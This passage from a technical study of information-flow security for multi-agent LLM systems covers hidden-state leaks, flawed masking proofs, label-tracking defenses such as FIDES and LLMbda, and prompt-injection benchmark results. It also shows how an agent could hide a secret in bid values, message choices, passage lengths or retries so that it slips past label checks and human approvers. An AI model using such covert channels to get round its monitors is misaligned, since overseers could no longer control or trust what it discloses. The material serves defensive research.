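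Three tokens and two layers are enough to show this. Let s be a token in Buyer's scratchpad, p a token in Buyer's public bid and b a token that Seller processes afterwards. The mask lets p attend to s and b attend to p, but blocks b from attending to s. To keep the arithmetic simple, give each token a single number as its hidden state, and let every layer replace that number with the average of all the states the token may attend to, including its own. In the two runs below, only s differs:

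| | Run with s = 8 | Run with s = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | p = 2, b = 4 | p = 2, b = 4 |
| After layer 1 | p = (8 + 2)/2 = 5, b = (2 + 4)/2 = 3 | p = (0 + 2)/2 = 1, b = (2 + 4)/2 = 3 |
| After layer 2 | b = (5 + 3)/2 = 4 | b = (1 + 3)/2 = 2 |

After one layer, b is the same in both runs, but after the second it differs, even though b never attended to s and the printed word at p is the same. Someone checking Seller's attention weights would find exactly zero weight on the scratchpad and miss the leak.

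Li and Guo (2026), in *Hasse Diagrams for Attention*, worked out the general rule. They write the mask as a matrix A of zeros and ones, with a one wherever information can pass from one position to another in a single layer. Every position can also pass information to itself, because each layer adds its result to the existing hidden state. If all layers use the same mask, the matrix for L layers is Aᴸ, computed with "and" and "or" in place of multiplication and addition. For the three tokens, this gives:

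| From | Reachable in one layer | Reachable in two layers |
|---|---|---|
| s | s, p | s, p, b |
| p | p, b | p, b |
| b | b | b |

Only a transitive mask is safe from such detours. A mask is transitive if, whenever it lets information pass from one token to a second and from the second to a third, it also lets information pass directly from the first to the third. But the marketplace needs the intransitive policy described earlier, which lets the scratchpad affect Seller only through the bid. No mask that stays the same in every layer can enforce this policy on a model with two or more layers.

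Different masks in different layers could break the chain. For example, p could attend to s only in the upper half of the model, and b could attend to p only in the lower half. But existing models learned to use attention in all layers, so this would probably make both roles perform worse.

Researchers have deliberately used the indirect path. *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) describes a model in which text after a "gist" token can attend to that token but not to the prompt before it. Training teaches the model to store the prompt's instructions in the gist token's hidden states. In ordinary prompts, most information seems to take the direct path. Xu and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B, direct attention carried a median of 71% of the effect of removing a piece of the prompt, which leaves a substantial share for indirect paths.

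### What hidden states carry in practice

*MEMENTO* measured how much masked text can still help a model through the cached states of visible text. Its models reason in blocks and write a short summary after each block, and the software then masks the block. With the same Qwen3-8B model, the experiment compared keeping each summary's cache entries, computed while the block was still visible, with recomputing them from the prompt and the summaries alone. The model wrote its summaries the same way in both cases. Accuracy on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition was 66.1% with the original entries and 50.8% with the recomputed ones.

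Some of this drop may have come from giving the model a kind of cache entry it hadn't seen in training. But *MEMENTO* also reports that probes recovered information from the summaries' cache entries that was missing from their text, so unfamiliarity probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

*Positions Are Not Facts* found a similar effect with facts that change. In one example, the text says that Mike Mignola created Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics, and that Andrew Stanton works for Pixar. An update then names Stanton as the creator. The software masks the old creator record, and the question is who employed the creator according to the earlier records. Three models answered 74 to 82% of such questions correctly. When the software recomputed the later states with the old record hidden, accuracy fell to between 33 and 60%. The company's name was usually still visible, but the link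 needed to choose it was gone.

These models were answering a question, and nobody was trying to extract a secret. *LCGuard* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested extraction directly. Its agents send each other key-value caches instead of text, and a decoder was trained to reconstruct the sender's private input from them. With unmodified caches from Qwen3-4B, the attack succeeded in 87 to 89% of cases. A learned filter that removed private information before sending reduced this to between 22 and 26%, which is still far from a guarantee of privacy. However, these caches included the entries for the private text itself, so an attacker who could see only the entries for Buyer's public words would have less information.

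Cache entries have room for far more information than the words they belong to. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the dimensions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. It has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so naming one token takes log₂ 128,000 ≈ 17 bits. It has 32 layers, and its hidden states contain 4,096 numbers divided among 32 attention heads, or 128 numbers per head. To save memory, the model stores keys and values for only 8 heads per layer. With 16-bit numbers, the cache entry for one token takes up

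2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 16 = 1,048,576 bits,

where the 2 is for keys and values. That is about 60,000 times as many bits as naming the token.

The million bits are the amount stored, and nobody has shown that one token leaks a million bits of secret information. Much of what people have recovered from caches is about each entry's token. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple linear decoder could identify that token from a single layer's entry, typically in 50 to 80% of cases. The token is not secret here, because Seller already knows which words Buyer wrote.

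*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) gives the best evidence that a vector can hold much more. It used optimization to adjust one input vector until a model could reproduce a whole text from it, for texts of up to 1,568 tokens. But searching for a vector this way is very different from a model producing one as a by-product of writing a bid. The result is relevant to Buyer mainly because Buyer's secret reserve is only 13.3 bits, so a tiny part of one token's cache entry could hold all of it.

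### Recomputing the public text

To fix the leak, the orchestrator recomputes the cache entries for Buyer's public words before any other role reads them. Buyer first writes its bid with full access to the scratchpad. The orchestrator then has the model process the public transcript again, with the bid but without the scratchpad, and gives Seller only the resulting cache entries.

In the three-token example, the software keeps the printed word at p but computes a new copy of its state. That copy can attend only to itself, so its state stays at 2. Seller's token then has the state (2 + 4)/2 = 3 after one layer and (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5 after two, whatever the value of s. The scratchpad can now affect Seller only through the choice of the word at p. This gives the model's part of the system the middle grade of guarantee, which is that the scratchpad has no effect except through released text.

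Every role's public text needs the same treatment. For example, Seller's replies come from states that depend on Seller's scratchpad, so the software has to recompute those states before Buyer or Mediator can read them.

The extra computation is modest. Suppose Buyer writes 400 private tokens and then a public bid of 40. Only the bid needs a second pass, so the model processes 480 tokens instead of 440, about 9% more. The added delay should be less than 9%, because the model writes tokens one at a time but can process existing text in parallel. If the server also keeps the original version of the bid for Buyer's own use, storing those 40 tokens takes another 5 megabytes with the Llama 3 model.

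Quality may also drop. The *MEMENTO* experiment shows how much a model can lose when it has only recomputed states. Seller is meant to lose the hidden information. Buyer should lose less than *MEMENTO*'s models did, because it can attend to its scratchpad again on its next turn, while they never got their masked blocks back.

Separate prompts do this automatically. Sharing one context can save memory, since all roles can use the same clean copy of the public transcript, but it also makes mistakes easier. Russinovich warns that if a server computes a shared cache while a private passage is visible and applies each user's mask only afterwards, the guarantee fails for every later request, without any error message.

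### The length of a hidden passage

Suppose the marketplace's rules end at position 100, followed by Buyer's masked scratchpad and then Seller's first token. Seller's first token is at position 138 if the scratchpad has 37 tokens and at position 238 if it has 137. Many models compute attention scores using the distance between two tokens, so the scratchpad's length changes how Seller's token attends to the rules.

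If the scratchpad can have any length from 1 to 256 tokens, its length can carry at most log₂ 256 = 8 bits, so two notes would be enough to encode the full reserve. For example, 7350 = 28 × 256 + 182, so a note of 29 tokens followed by one of 183 would encode it, with 1 added to each length to avoid zero. Seller's model may not be able to read lengths this precisely from its attention scores, so 8 bits per note is an upper limit. The rough position of the gap is easy to detect, though. Russinovich trained a classifier to find the hidden passage's position from the model's internal states, and it was right almost every time, even with the barrier on.

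Padding reduces the channel's capacity but doesn't close it. If the orchestrator pads every scratchpad to a multiple of 64 tokens, the only possible lengths are 64, 128, 192 and 256, which carry 2 bits. Seven notes could still transmit the whole reserve, since 4⁷ = 16,384 is more than 10,000. Padding every scratchpad to 256 tokens would leave no information in the length, but would often waste space.

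A cleaner solution is to give each role its own position counter. The software numbers the public transcript as if the scratchpads didn't exist, and numbers each scratchpad separately. Seller's first token is then always at position 101, and the distances between public tokens no longer depend on hidden text.

Models seem to tolerate this kind of renumbering well. When *Positions Are Not Facts* removed the masked entries from the cache and renumbered the later ones, accuracy on questions about the earlier records changed by −0.2 to +1.2 percentage points. Separate counters don't hide the scratchpad's length from someone who can measure response times or memory use. Russinovich's bit-for-bit result applies only to a fixed length, so anyone relying on separate counters should repeat the test with scratchpads of different lengths.

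### Recurrent layers and experts

Recurrent layers need a different kind of barrier, since an attention mask doesn't block their running memory. A recurrent layer updates this memory at each token, roughly as

new memory = d × old memory + w,

where d determines how much of the old memory remains and w is what the token adds.

Setting w to zero for scratchpad tokens isn't enough to hide them. It stops them from adding to the memory, but d still scales what is already there. If the memory is 10 before a hidden token, it becomes 9 when d = 0.9 and 2 when d = 0.2, and this difference can affect the outputs at later tokens. Xu and colleagues proved that both effects exist in Mamba-2, a common type of recurrent layer.

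Russinovich solves this by running the recurrent layers a second time as if the hidden tokens weren't there, and letting tokens outside the span use only the memory from this second run. For Buyer, the software would keep one memory that includes the scratchpad for Buyer's turns, and another built only from public words for everyone else.

Masks designed to save computation usually don't block every path that information can take. In *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), a model specifies which parts of its context it needs, and the server skips the rest. The mask applies only to layers with full attention, because recurrent layers already take little computation. This is sensible for speed, but if a developer reused the mechanism to protect a scratchpad, information could still leak through the recurrent layers.

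In each expert layer of a mixture-of-experts model, a small routing network sends each token to a few of many specialized subnetworks. If each token's route depends only on its own hidden state, the layer passes no information between positions and the proof still holds. But gpt-oss-120B gave bit-identical results only when the software computed every expert for every token, probably because servers process tokens with the same expert as a group, and the size of the group affects rounding. Computing every expert loses most of the efficiency that such models are designed for. If each expert can process only a limited number of tokens, one token can directly affect how the model processes another, even when they come from different customers' requests on a shared server.

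The ten models needed the following changes:

| Type of model | Models tested | What the barrier required |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-4-31B, OLMo-32B, MiniCPM3-4B | An extra condition in the attention mask |
| Attention and recurrent layers | Qwen3.5-4B, Falcon-H1-0.5B, recurrentgemma-2B, granite-4.0-h-micro | The mask and a second run of the recurrent layers |
| Attention and experts | gpt-oss-120B | The mask and computation of every expert |
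| Attention, recurrent layers and experts | Qwen3-Coder-80B | The mask, a second run and a token-by-token check of the experts |

### The Contextual Integrity Verification proof

A published proof may not match the mask it describes. Gupta (2025), in *Can AI Keep a Secret?*, proposed Contextual Integrity Verification, a system meant mainly to stop hostile text, such as an instruction hidden in a web page, from taking over the model. It gives every token a trust level based on its source, with the developer's system prompt at the top, followed by the user, tools, documents and web pages. A cryptographic signature makes any change to a token's level detectable, and an attention mask controls which levels may affect which.

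The printed mask blocks a token i from attending to a token j if Tᵢ < Tⱼ, where T is a token's trust level, so low-trust tokens can't attend to high-trust ones. The theorem is about the opposite protection, that a token p has no effect on the final hidden state of a token q with higher trust. The proof relies on the mask giving zero weight when q attends to p, but the printed mask allows this because q has the higher trust.

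A single layer is enough for a counterexample. Suppose a web token with trust 20 comes before a user token with trust 80, and the layer uses the averaging rule from the three-token example. If the web token's state is 2 and the user token's is 4, the user token's new state is 3. Changing the web token's state to 6 changes the user token's new state to 5, which contradicts the theorem.

The mask does guarantee that if p has lower trust than q, then q has no effect on p, which is the printed theorem with the two tokens swapped. Each permitted step takes information to a token with the same or higher trust, so no chain of steps can take it to a lower level. This protects secrets in high-trust text from low-trust readers, which is one of Gupta's stated goals, but doesn't protect high-trust text from manipulation. Reversing the mask would make the printed theorem true, but low-trust tokens could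 then read high-trust secrets. Applying both masks at once would achieve both goals, but tokens could then attend only to tokens at their own level.

Even with a corrected mask, the printed theorem would have little bearing on the usual attack. In Gupta's example, the system prompt comes first, then the user's request and then the web page. Language models of this type attend only to earlier text, so the web page can't affect the hidden states of the system prompt or the request even without the new mask. The attack works through the reply, which the model writes after reading all three. Russinovich similarly notes that the system still lets the model read untrusted text as it writes.

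Trust levels of this kind also don't solve Buyer's problem. The printed mask lets the bid p attend to the scratchpad s only if Tₚ ≥ Tₛ, and lets Seller's token b attend to the bid only if T_b ≥ Tₚ. Together these conditions imply T_b ≥ Tₛ, so Seller may read the scratchpad as well. Gupta's rule for new text fails differently, because it gives each generated token the lowest trust level in the text before it. If the scratchpad has high trust and the public transcript has low trust, Buyer's bid gets low trust and can't attend to the scratchpad, so Buyer would have to bid without knowing its own limit.

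An optional part of the system adds a length channel. It multiplies each update to a token's hidden state by 0.8ⁿ, where n is the number of tokens with higher trust, but never by less than 0.01. Taken literally, this reveals the exact length of a hidden passage of up to 20 tokens and shrinks updates to 1% for anything longer. Gupta says that a user token receives a factor of 0.8 when a system prompt is present, but the formula gives 0.8 only if that prompt is one token long. The program may therefore count trust levels instead of tokens. Leaving this part out doesn't seem to reduce protection, since the reported success rate of attacks was 0% with or without it.

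Gupta also describes replacing the "20 decoder layers" of Llama-3-8B, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists 32. Unless 20 is a typo, 12 layers ran without the mask, and neither version of the theorem would apply.

None of the 346 attack prompts in Gupta's tests succeeded, compared with about half on the unprotected model. This is evidence about the program Gupta ran, but it can't show which way the program's mask works, because an attack can fail for many reasons. Russinovich's substitution test could show that. A tester would change only the high-trust text and check whether any low-trust state changes, then do the reverse with the low-trust text placed first.

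## Proofs about the program that routes messages

Separate prompts protect a scratchpad only if the orchestrator assembles them correctly. Label tracking lets the orchestrator catch its own mistakes in doing so. Every value carries a label that lists who may read it. When the orchestrator combines two values, the result keeps only the readers on both lists, so anything it computes from private data is private too. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule in FIDES, a Microsoft system for AI agents.

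### One round of the negotiation

Here is a loop for the marketplace. The function `label` attaches a list of readers to a text, `+` joins two texts and keeps only the readers they share, and `release` is the only function that can add readers.

```
 1  everyone = {Buyer, Seller, Mediator}
 2  transcript = label("", everyone)
 3  pad[Buyer] = label("limit 7350", {Buyer})
 4  pad[Seller] = label("minimum 5200", {Seller})
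 5  pad[Mediator] = label("", {Mediator})
 6  repeat for 20 rounds:
 7      for role in (Buyer, Seller, Mediator):
 8          prompt = transcript + pad[role]
 9          check that role may read prompt
10          reply = model(prompt)
11          pad[role] = pad[role] + reply.private
12          transcript = transcript + release(reply.public, everyone)
```

In the first round, the labels develop like this:

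| Line | Value | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| 8, Buyer's turn | Prompt: the transcript and "limit 7350" | everyone ∩ {Buyer} = {Buyer} |
| 10 | Reply: a private note, "open low", and a public message, "I bid 6000" | {Buyer} |
| 11 | Buyer's scratchpad with the new note | {Buyer} |
| 12 | "I bid 6000" after release | everyone |
| 12 | The transcript with the bid | everyone |
| 8, Seller's turn | Prompt: the transcript and "minimum 5200" | everyone ∩ {Seller} = {Seller} |

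If the programmer forgets `release` on line 12, Buyer becomes the transcript's only reader. Seller's next prompt combines the transcript with a text that only Seller may read, so the prompt has no readers, and the check on line 9 stops the program before it calls the model.

The tracker treats the model as an unknown function. It can't determine which parts of the prompt influenced which words of the reply, so it gives the whole reply the label of the whole prompt. Even "Good morning" is private if Buyer wrote it with the scratchpad in its prompt. Every such reply has to pass through `release` to reach Seller, so a reviewer who trusts the tracker can concentrate on that function.

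Messages that don't need the secret can avoid this step. Costa and colleagues mention a method that finds the parts of a prompt that matter for a reply and regenerates the reply from only those parts. If Seller asks where to deliver the goods, the orchestrator could call the model for Buyer without the scratchpad, and the answer would be public from the start. The orchestrator should decide whether to do this using only the public transcript, because a decision based on the scratchpad could reveal information about it.

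### What FIDES guarantees

In FIDES, a model reads a conversation and requests tool calls, such as reading a file or sending an email. Before a call that sends text, the program checks that every recipient is on the text's list of readers. In the marketplace, posting a message to the public transcript would be a call that sends text.

The guarantee for this loop is a property called explicit secrecy. Let d₁ be the stored data at the start of a run, and let g be the combined effect of that run's tool calls on the stored data. For any d₂ with the same public data as d₁, explicit secrecy requires that

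g(d₁) and g(d₂) have the same public data.

The calls in g are the ones the agent made when it started from d₁. Starting from d₂, it might have made different calls, but the definition doesn't take this into account. It therefore ignores anything an observer could learn from the agent's decisions. This program shows the consequence:

```
a = label("Hi", everyone)
b = label("Hello", everyone)
if reserve >= 5000: post(b)
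else: post(a)
```

With a reserve of 7350, the effect of the run is to post "Hello". Applying the same effect to data with a reserve of 4200 also posts "Hello", so the program satisfies explicit secrecy. But running the program with a reserve of 4200 would post "Hi", so Seller learns one bit. The check on recipients doesn't prevent this either, because it uses the label of the text, and both greetings are public.

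Costa and colleagues accept this kind of leak. They argue that a stricter rule would essentially forbid any publicly visible call once the agent has read private data, and they describe the information that decisions can reveal as limited. But the limit applies to each decision separately, so fourteen greetings, one for each binary digit of the reserve, would reveal the whole number.

Read literally, the definition has a larger gap, because it treats the conversation as part of the program rather than as data. If a tool call returns 7350 to the model and the model then asks to post "7350", the definition allows the post, because the run posts that fixed text whatever the store contains. FIDES would still block it, since the model's reply inherits the private label. The software is therefore stricter than the property it guarantees when text passes through a model, which is how Buyer's reserve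 would normally leak.

### What LLMbda guarantees

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Its interpreter also keeps a label for the decisions that led to the current step. This label is private inside a branch that depends on the reserve. The interpreter doesn't let a private step add to a public conversation, so the greeting program would stop with an error for either reserve.

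It might seem enough to mark the conversation as private at that point and carry on. But a program can also reveal a secret through something it leaves unchanged. Garby and colleagues found such a leak in CaMeL, an earlier agent defense that tracks labels through Python-like code. Here is a version for Buyer:

```
1  maybe_low = true
2  high = true
3  if reserve >= 5000: maybe_low = false
4  if maybe_low: high = false
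5  if high: post("Hello")
```

Suppose the tracker marks a variable as private only when the program changes it inside a private branch. If the reserve is 7350, line 3 makes `maybe_low` false and private. The program then skips the change on line 4, so `high` stays true and public. If the reserve is 4200, the program skips the change on line 3, so `maybe_low` stays true and line 4 makes `high` false. Line 5 therefore posts "Hello" only for the higher reserve, although the tracker marks `high` as public in both cases. LLMbda's rule would stop the program on line 3 when it was about to change a public value inside a private branch.

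The main theorem covers every program in the language, including programs that run code the model has written. Take two starting states that look the same to an observer, such as two that differ only in Buyer's reserve. Let μ(v) and ν(v) be the probabilities, in the two cases, that the program finishes and the observer sees v. The theorem guarantees that there are numbers ω(v), with a sum of at most 1, such that

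μ(v) ≤ ω(v) and ν(v) ≤ ω(v) for every v.

If the program always finishes, μ and ν each add up to 1, so both must equal ω. The observer then sees the same probabilities for both reserves. This excludes the earlier example in which Buyer says "Hi" 90% of the time for low reserves and "Hello" 90% of the time for high ones, because ω would have to be at least 90% for each greeting, which adds up to 180%.

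The property's full name is termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference, because a program that sometimes fails to finish can reveal more. Suppose a program picks "Hi" or "Hello" at random, then runs forever if the greeting doesn't match the reserve. It finishes with "Hi" half the time for low reserves, and with "Hello" half the time for high reserves. Setting ω to 50% for each greeting satisfies the theorem, but any greeting that Seller receives reveals with certainty whether the reserve is low or high.

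The proof constructs ω using a second, imaginary interpreter, which skips each piece of the computation as soon as its label becomes private and puts an empty value in its place. Skipping never makes a program less likely to finish, so every outcome is at least as probable under the imaginary interpreter as under the real one. Since the imaginary interpreter never uses private data, it gives the same probabilities for both reserves, and these probabilities serve as ω. Lean has checked the proof, and the theorems cover the interpreter that calls the model, which is also written in Lean.

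The proof holds regardless of what the model writes. It requires the developer to label private data correctly, and it treats all tools and data sources as part of the program, which Garby and colleagues list as a limitation.

Buyer also needs to release information, which makes a proof harder. LLMbda has an operation that relabels untrusted data as trusted, and a second theorem shows that using it can't leak secrets. But relabelling private data as public removes the protection that Buyer needs. A proof of the middle grade of guarantee for the marketplace would have to treat each released message as a new public input, and nobody has yet derived such a proof from this theorem.

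| | FIDES | LLMbda |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Explicit secrecy | Termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference |
| Private branch that picks one of two public messages | Permits it | Stops the program |
| Assumption about the model | Always gives the same reply to the same prompt | Replies at random, with probabilities that depend on the conversation |
| Programs covered | One agent loop, with any tools | Every program in the language |
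| Outside the guarantee | Decisions, timing, packet lengths | Whether the program finishes, timing |

Both groups tested their systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does tasks such as banking or sending messages while an attacker uses text to try to divert it. With its policy checks on, FIDES stopped every attack, whereas 152 attacks succeeded against a simple agent without checks. An agent written in LLMbda resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks in the banking tasks. In both failures, the user had told the agent to make whatever payment was listed in a file, and the attacker had changed the file.

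These results are weaker evidence for Buyer than they seem. The benchmark mainly tests whether hostile text can take control of an agent, not whether an agent leaks a secret in its own messages. Garby and colleagues also estimate that in about two-thirds of the task and attack combinations in the banking tests, the attack would fail even without label tracking, because the agent writes its plan before it reads the hostile text and the plan never includes the action the attacker wants.

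### Releasing a limited answer

What Seller can learn from Buyer's messages depends on what `release` lets through. FIDES can limit this by adding a type to each label, such as yes-or-no, a choice from a fixed list, or free text. A separate model reads the private data, and the software lets it generate only answers of the required type. The policy can then allow narrow types to be released but not free text. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most 1 bit, and a choice among k prepared messages reveals at most log₂ k bits. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests because few tasks needed it.

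For Buyer, the limits would be:

| What Buyer may release on a turn | Possible answers | Most it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or refuse | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of 16 prepared messages | 16 | 4 bits |
| A bid in multiples of 500 | 20 | 4.3 bits |
| Any four-digit bid | 10,000 | 13.3 bits |

Restricting Buyer to a four-digit number would remove all its text, but the number could still encode the whole reserve. A choice from a list of 16 messages conveys less information, but four such choices are enough to encode any reserve.

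Silence also counts as an answer, so if Buyer can send one fixed message or nothing, it has two options and can reveal 1 bit. The list must be fixed before anyone consults the secret. If Buyer could write its own list, it could include only "7350", and the formula would give log₂ 1 = 0 bits even though the message reveals everything. For LLMbda, Garby and colleagues describe a similar filter that relabels only values from a fixed list, but they leave a formal proof of its log₂ bound to future work.

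*MNC* (Minimum-Necessary Communication; Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of prepared disclosures to whole messages. In one example, an agent has information about when and why a user is busy, and a coordinator needs a meeting time. The application prepares several possible disclosures, such as the full explanation, a redacted summary, a statement of whether a time is possible, or one selected time. The program discards any that break the rules or don't give the coordinator enough information to do its job, then sends the remaining one with the lowest estimated risk.

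A choice among these four disclosures can reveal more than log₂ 4 = 2 bits, because the application fills them in from private data. If the calendar has 40 possible meeting times, the selected time alone can reveal up to log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 bits. The formula's k must therefore count every text the program could send, not just the kinds of text.

MNC also controls what happens after a release. Each disclosure carries a contract that specifies its purpose, recipient, permitted fields and expiry date, where it may go next and whether anyone may store it. Text derived from the disclosure can have tighter limits but not looser ones. In a test where every method released the same text, a filter that only rewrote messages allowed 99.9% of forbidden later uses, such as forwarding and permanent storage, compared with 0.4% when contracts were used. For example, a contract could forbid the marketplace from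 storing Buyer's bids, so that Seller couldn't consult them in the next negotiation with the same user.

These limits make some tasks harder to complete. Xu and colleagues tested MNC on 400 tasks that required an agent to share evidence drawn from private data, much as Buyer does. Forbidden disclosures fell from 58.4% to 4.2% of cases, but task success also fell, from 86.5% to 68.4%. In 22.8% of cases, the system declined to send anything.

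### When labels spread

Combining data can only remove readers, so an agent that reads widely may end up unable to send anything. Suppose the marketplace lets Mediator read both scratchpads. Buyer's scratchpad then has the readers {Buyer, Mediator}, and Seller's has {Seller, Mediator}. A settlement based on both has only Mediator as a reader, so Mediator can't show it to either side without a release.

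The remedy is to keep restricted data out of any step that doesn't need it. FIDES puts such data into variables, which the main model can pass to a tool without reading. ELBA, a system from *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), can run part of a program in isolation. That part takes on whatever restrictions it needs and returns a sealed result, so the rest of the program keeps its old label. Separate roles already work in much the same way. The orchestrator stores Buyer's scratchpad but makes no decisions based on it, so Seller's prompts don't inherit Buyer's label.

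These methods help, but the remaining cost is large. The table shows how many AgentDojo tasks each system completed with no attack under way:

| System | Model | Tasks | Without policy checks | With policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent | GPT-4o | Messaging | 93% | 20% |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | Messaging | 64% | 48% |
| CaMeL | Claude Opus 4.8 | Messaging | 76% | 29% |
| ELBA | Claude Opus 4.8 | Messaging | 76% | 43% |
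| CaMeL | GPT-5.2 | Banking | 67% | 38% |
| LLMbda's agent | GPT-5.2 | Banking | Not tested | 75% |

The first two rows come from Costa and colleagues, the next two from Zhou and colleagues, and the last two from Garby and colleagues. Even with more capable models, the policies still block some legitimate tasks. LLMbda's agent did best partly because it could relabel untrusted data as trusted in its own plans. Without that permission, another model, Qwen3.7-plus, completed 30 of 48 runs instead of 36.

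The checks matter most when an attacker has already taken over part of the system. Zhou and colleagues simulated this by making subagents carry out the attacker's instructions. ELBA resisted all 735 attacks with each of four models when policies were on, but only 425 to 621, depending on the model, when they were off.

### When people must approve releases

If a policy blocks an action, the program can ask a person to approve it. But *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic showing that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve about 93% of permission requests and pay less attention as requests accumulate.

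Label tracking can reduce the number of approval requests, because the program needs to ask only when it can't show that an action is safe. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, measured this on AgentDojo with o3-mini. An agent that asked before every consequential action needed an average of 48.2 approvals across all the tasks it completed. Label checks reduced this to 32.4 with the same completion rate, and FIDES needed 18.8. A version of FIDES with the policies written into its tool descriptions completed 59.1% of tasks without any approval, compared with 24.3% for the agent that always asked.

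Kim and colleagues found a larger reduction in approvals for agents that run shell commands. Their program monitors which files and websites each command reads, and requests approval only if the results would break the policy. Compared with a permissive sandbox, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals per completed task on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, but task completion fell by 9.7 percentage points. On a set of office tasks, it needed 5.8 times fewer approvals, and completion fell by 7.9 points.

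Buyer would benefit much less, because the benefit comes from actions that need no release, and nearly everything Buyer says in a negotiation needs one. A person is also unlikely to notice a coded message, since a bid of 5073 looks like any other bid. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to let users declassify data wholesale, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the situation. For Buyer, a fixed rule that permits only narrow types of answer seems more practical than asking its user about every bid. A second model could also judge each message, but it would make mistakes of its own.

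### Failures and response times

The theorems don't cover failures or response times, but Garby and colleagues prove a limit for failures. If we add up how much the probability of each visible result differs between two secrets, the total is at most twice the average probability that the program doesn't finish. If Buyer's program fails in 1% of runs for either reserve, the total is at most two percentage points. The total increase equals the total decrease in this case, so the probability of any visible result can differ by at most one percentage point between the two reserves.

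That limit applies to a single run, and retries can multiply the leak. CaMeL runs its label checks inside an ordinary Python loop that retries after a failure and doesn't track labels. An attacker could make each attempt succeed or fail depending on one bit of a secret, so 14 attempts would be enough to extract Buyer's reserve. LLMbda's agent avoids this by testing its code on artificial data until it works, before running it on real data. The marketplace could likewise test Buyer's program with invented reserves and then allow one attempt per turn.

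Preventing leaks through response times requires measures outside the labelled program. If the orchestrator sends replies on a fixed schedule, someone still has to check that the network and the server keep to that schedule, because neither proof models the network or the server.

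## Auditing the system with a shared resource matrix

A proof covers only what its model of the system includes. Millen had just proved that an operating system kernel obeyed the Bell–LaPadula model, a standard set of access rules for classified data, when he learned that its disk quota was a covert channel. Access control models of that kind don't represent covert channels. In an audit, the auditor instead lists everything in the system that one party can change and another can notice, then checks whether each item can be used to pass information.

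### What US evaluations required

In August 1983, the US Defense Department published criteria for evaluating secure computer systems, which people often call the Orange Book. The criteria sort systems into classes, from D at the bottom to A1 at the top. Developers had to search for covert channels only from class B2 upwards:

| Class | What the developer had to search for | Where to search, according to the 1993 guide |
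|---|---|---|
| B2 | Storage channels | Manuals and the written design, preferably also the source code |
| B3 | Storage and timing channels | The same, with scenarios for every independent source of timing, such as the main processor and the input/output processors |
| A1 | Storage and timing channels, using formal methods | A formal specification, preferably also the source code |

Developers also had to measure or estimate the maximum rate of every channel they found. The system had to be able to log the events someone could use to exploit a known storage channel.

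The criteria didn't prescribe a search method, but the National Computer Security Center's guide rules out undocumented, ad hoc searches. An independent evaluator who applies the same method to the same information should find the same channels.

The Common Criteria, an international standard, has since replaced the Orange Book, but universities still teach the Orange Book's search methods. UC Davis' *ECS 235B, Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026) lists the shared resource matrix alongside noninterference and information flow analysis.

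### Tracing every flow

The guide represents a covert channel as a variable together with the operations that can change it and those that can reveal it. An auditor can look for these in the manuals, the design specification or the source code. Every finished system has manuals, but they describe it only from the outside and usually appear too late for anyone to change the design. Specifications are available earlier but can be incomplete. In SCOMP, a Honeywell system that reached class A1, a significant amount of code, including code for performance monitoring and debugging, had no counterpart in the formal specification. An audit that relies on a specification could likewise miss an orchestrator's logging code.

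The most mechanical search method follows information through a program line by line. The statement `a = b` moves information from b to a. If a program sets w to b when v = k and to c otherwise, information also flows from v to w, because someone who reads w can sometimes infer which branch the program took. For each flow, a tool writes a formula that requires the destination to be at least as secret as the source, and a theorem prover tries to prove it. People then investigate the formulas it fails to prove.

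Most flagged flows are false alarms. The SCOMP analysis left 68 formulas unproved, and only 14 of them pointed to covert channels. Another tool flagged 117 flows in a program of about 20 lines, and all but one were harmless. This is partly because these tools give every variable a fixed secrecy level, although an internal variable may hold data of different levels at different times. They also don't account for permission checks the program makes before letting information through.

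Tsai, Gligor and Chandersekaran avoided these false alarms in Secure Xenix, IBM's hardened version of Unix. They worked out which operations could change or reveal each variable, and applied the security policy only at the end. Doing this by hand took two programmer-years.

According to Millen, people preferred the shared resource matrix to flow analysis because they could apply it using only a summary of the system's commands, though he doesn't recommend relying on the summary alone. The guide shows why by comparing a matrix for three Secure Xenix variables, built from the manuals, with an automated analysis of the source code. The matrix omitted about half of the operations that used one variable and a third of those that used another.

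### Kemmerer's method

*Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (Kemmerer, 1983) demonstrates the method on a small system of processes (running programs) and files. The system has eight operations, including writing to a file, locking it and opening it for reading. A process must lock a file before writing to it, and can't lock it while any process has it open. Each file's "in-use set" lists the processes that have it open.

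The auditor begins by listing the operations and the attributes that processes share. Each attribute of an object gets its own entry, because one process may be able to see only whether a file is locked while another can see only its size.

The next step is to mark R where an operation reads an attribute and M where it modifies one. Checking an attribute to decide what to do also counts as reading it. In a written description, words such as "if" and "checks" usually indicate an R, while "set" and "replace" indicate an M.

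The auditor then adds indirect reads, which Kemmerer calls taking the transitive closure. If one operation reads an attribute that another operation modifies, it may also learn about whatever the other operation read. The auditor adds an R for each of these attributes and repeats the process until no new entries appear. In this part of Kemmerer's matrix, a lower-case r marks an indirect read:

| Operation | Whether the file is locked | In-use set |
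|---|---|---|
| Write to a file | R | r |
| Lock a file | R, M | R |
| Open a file | R | R, M |

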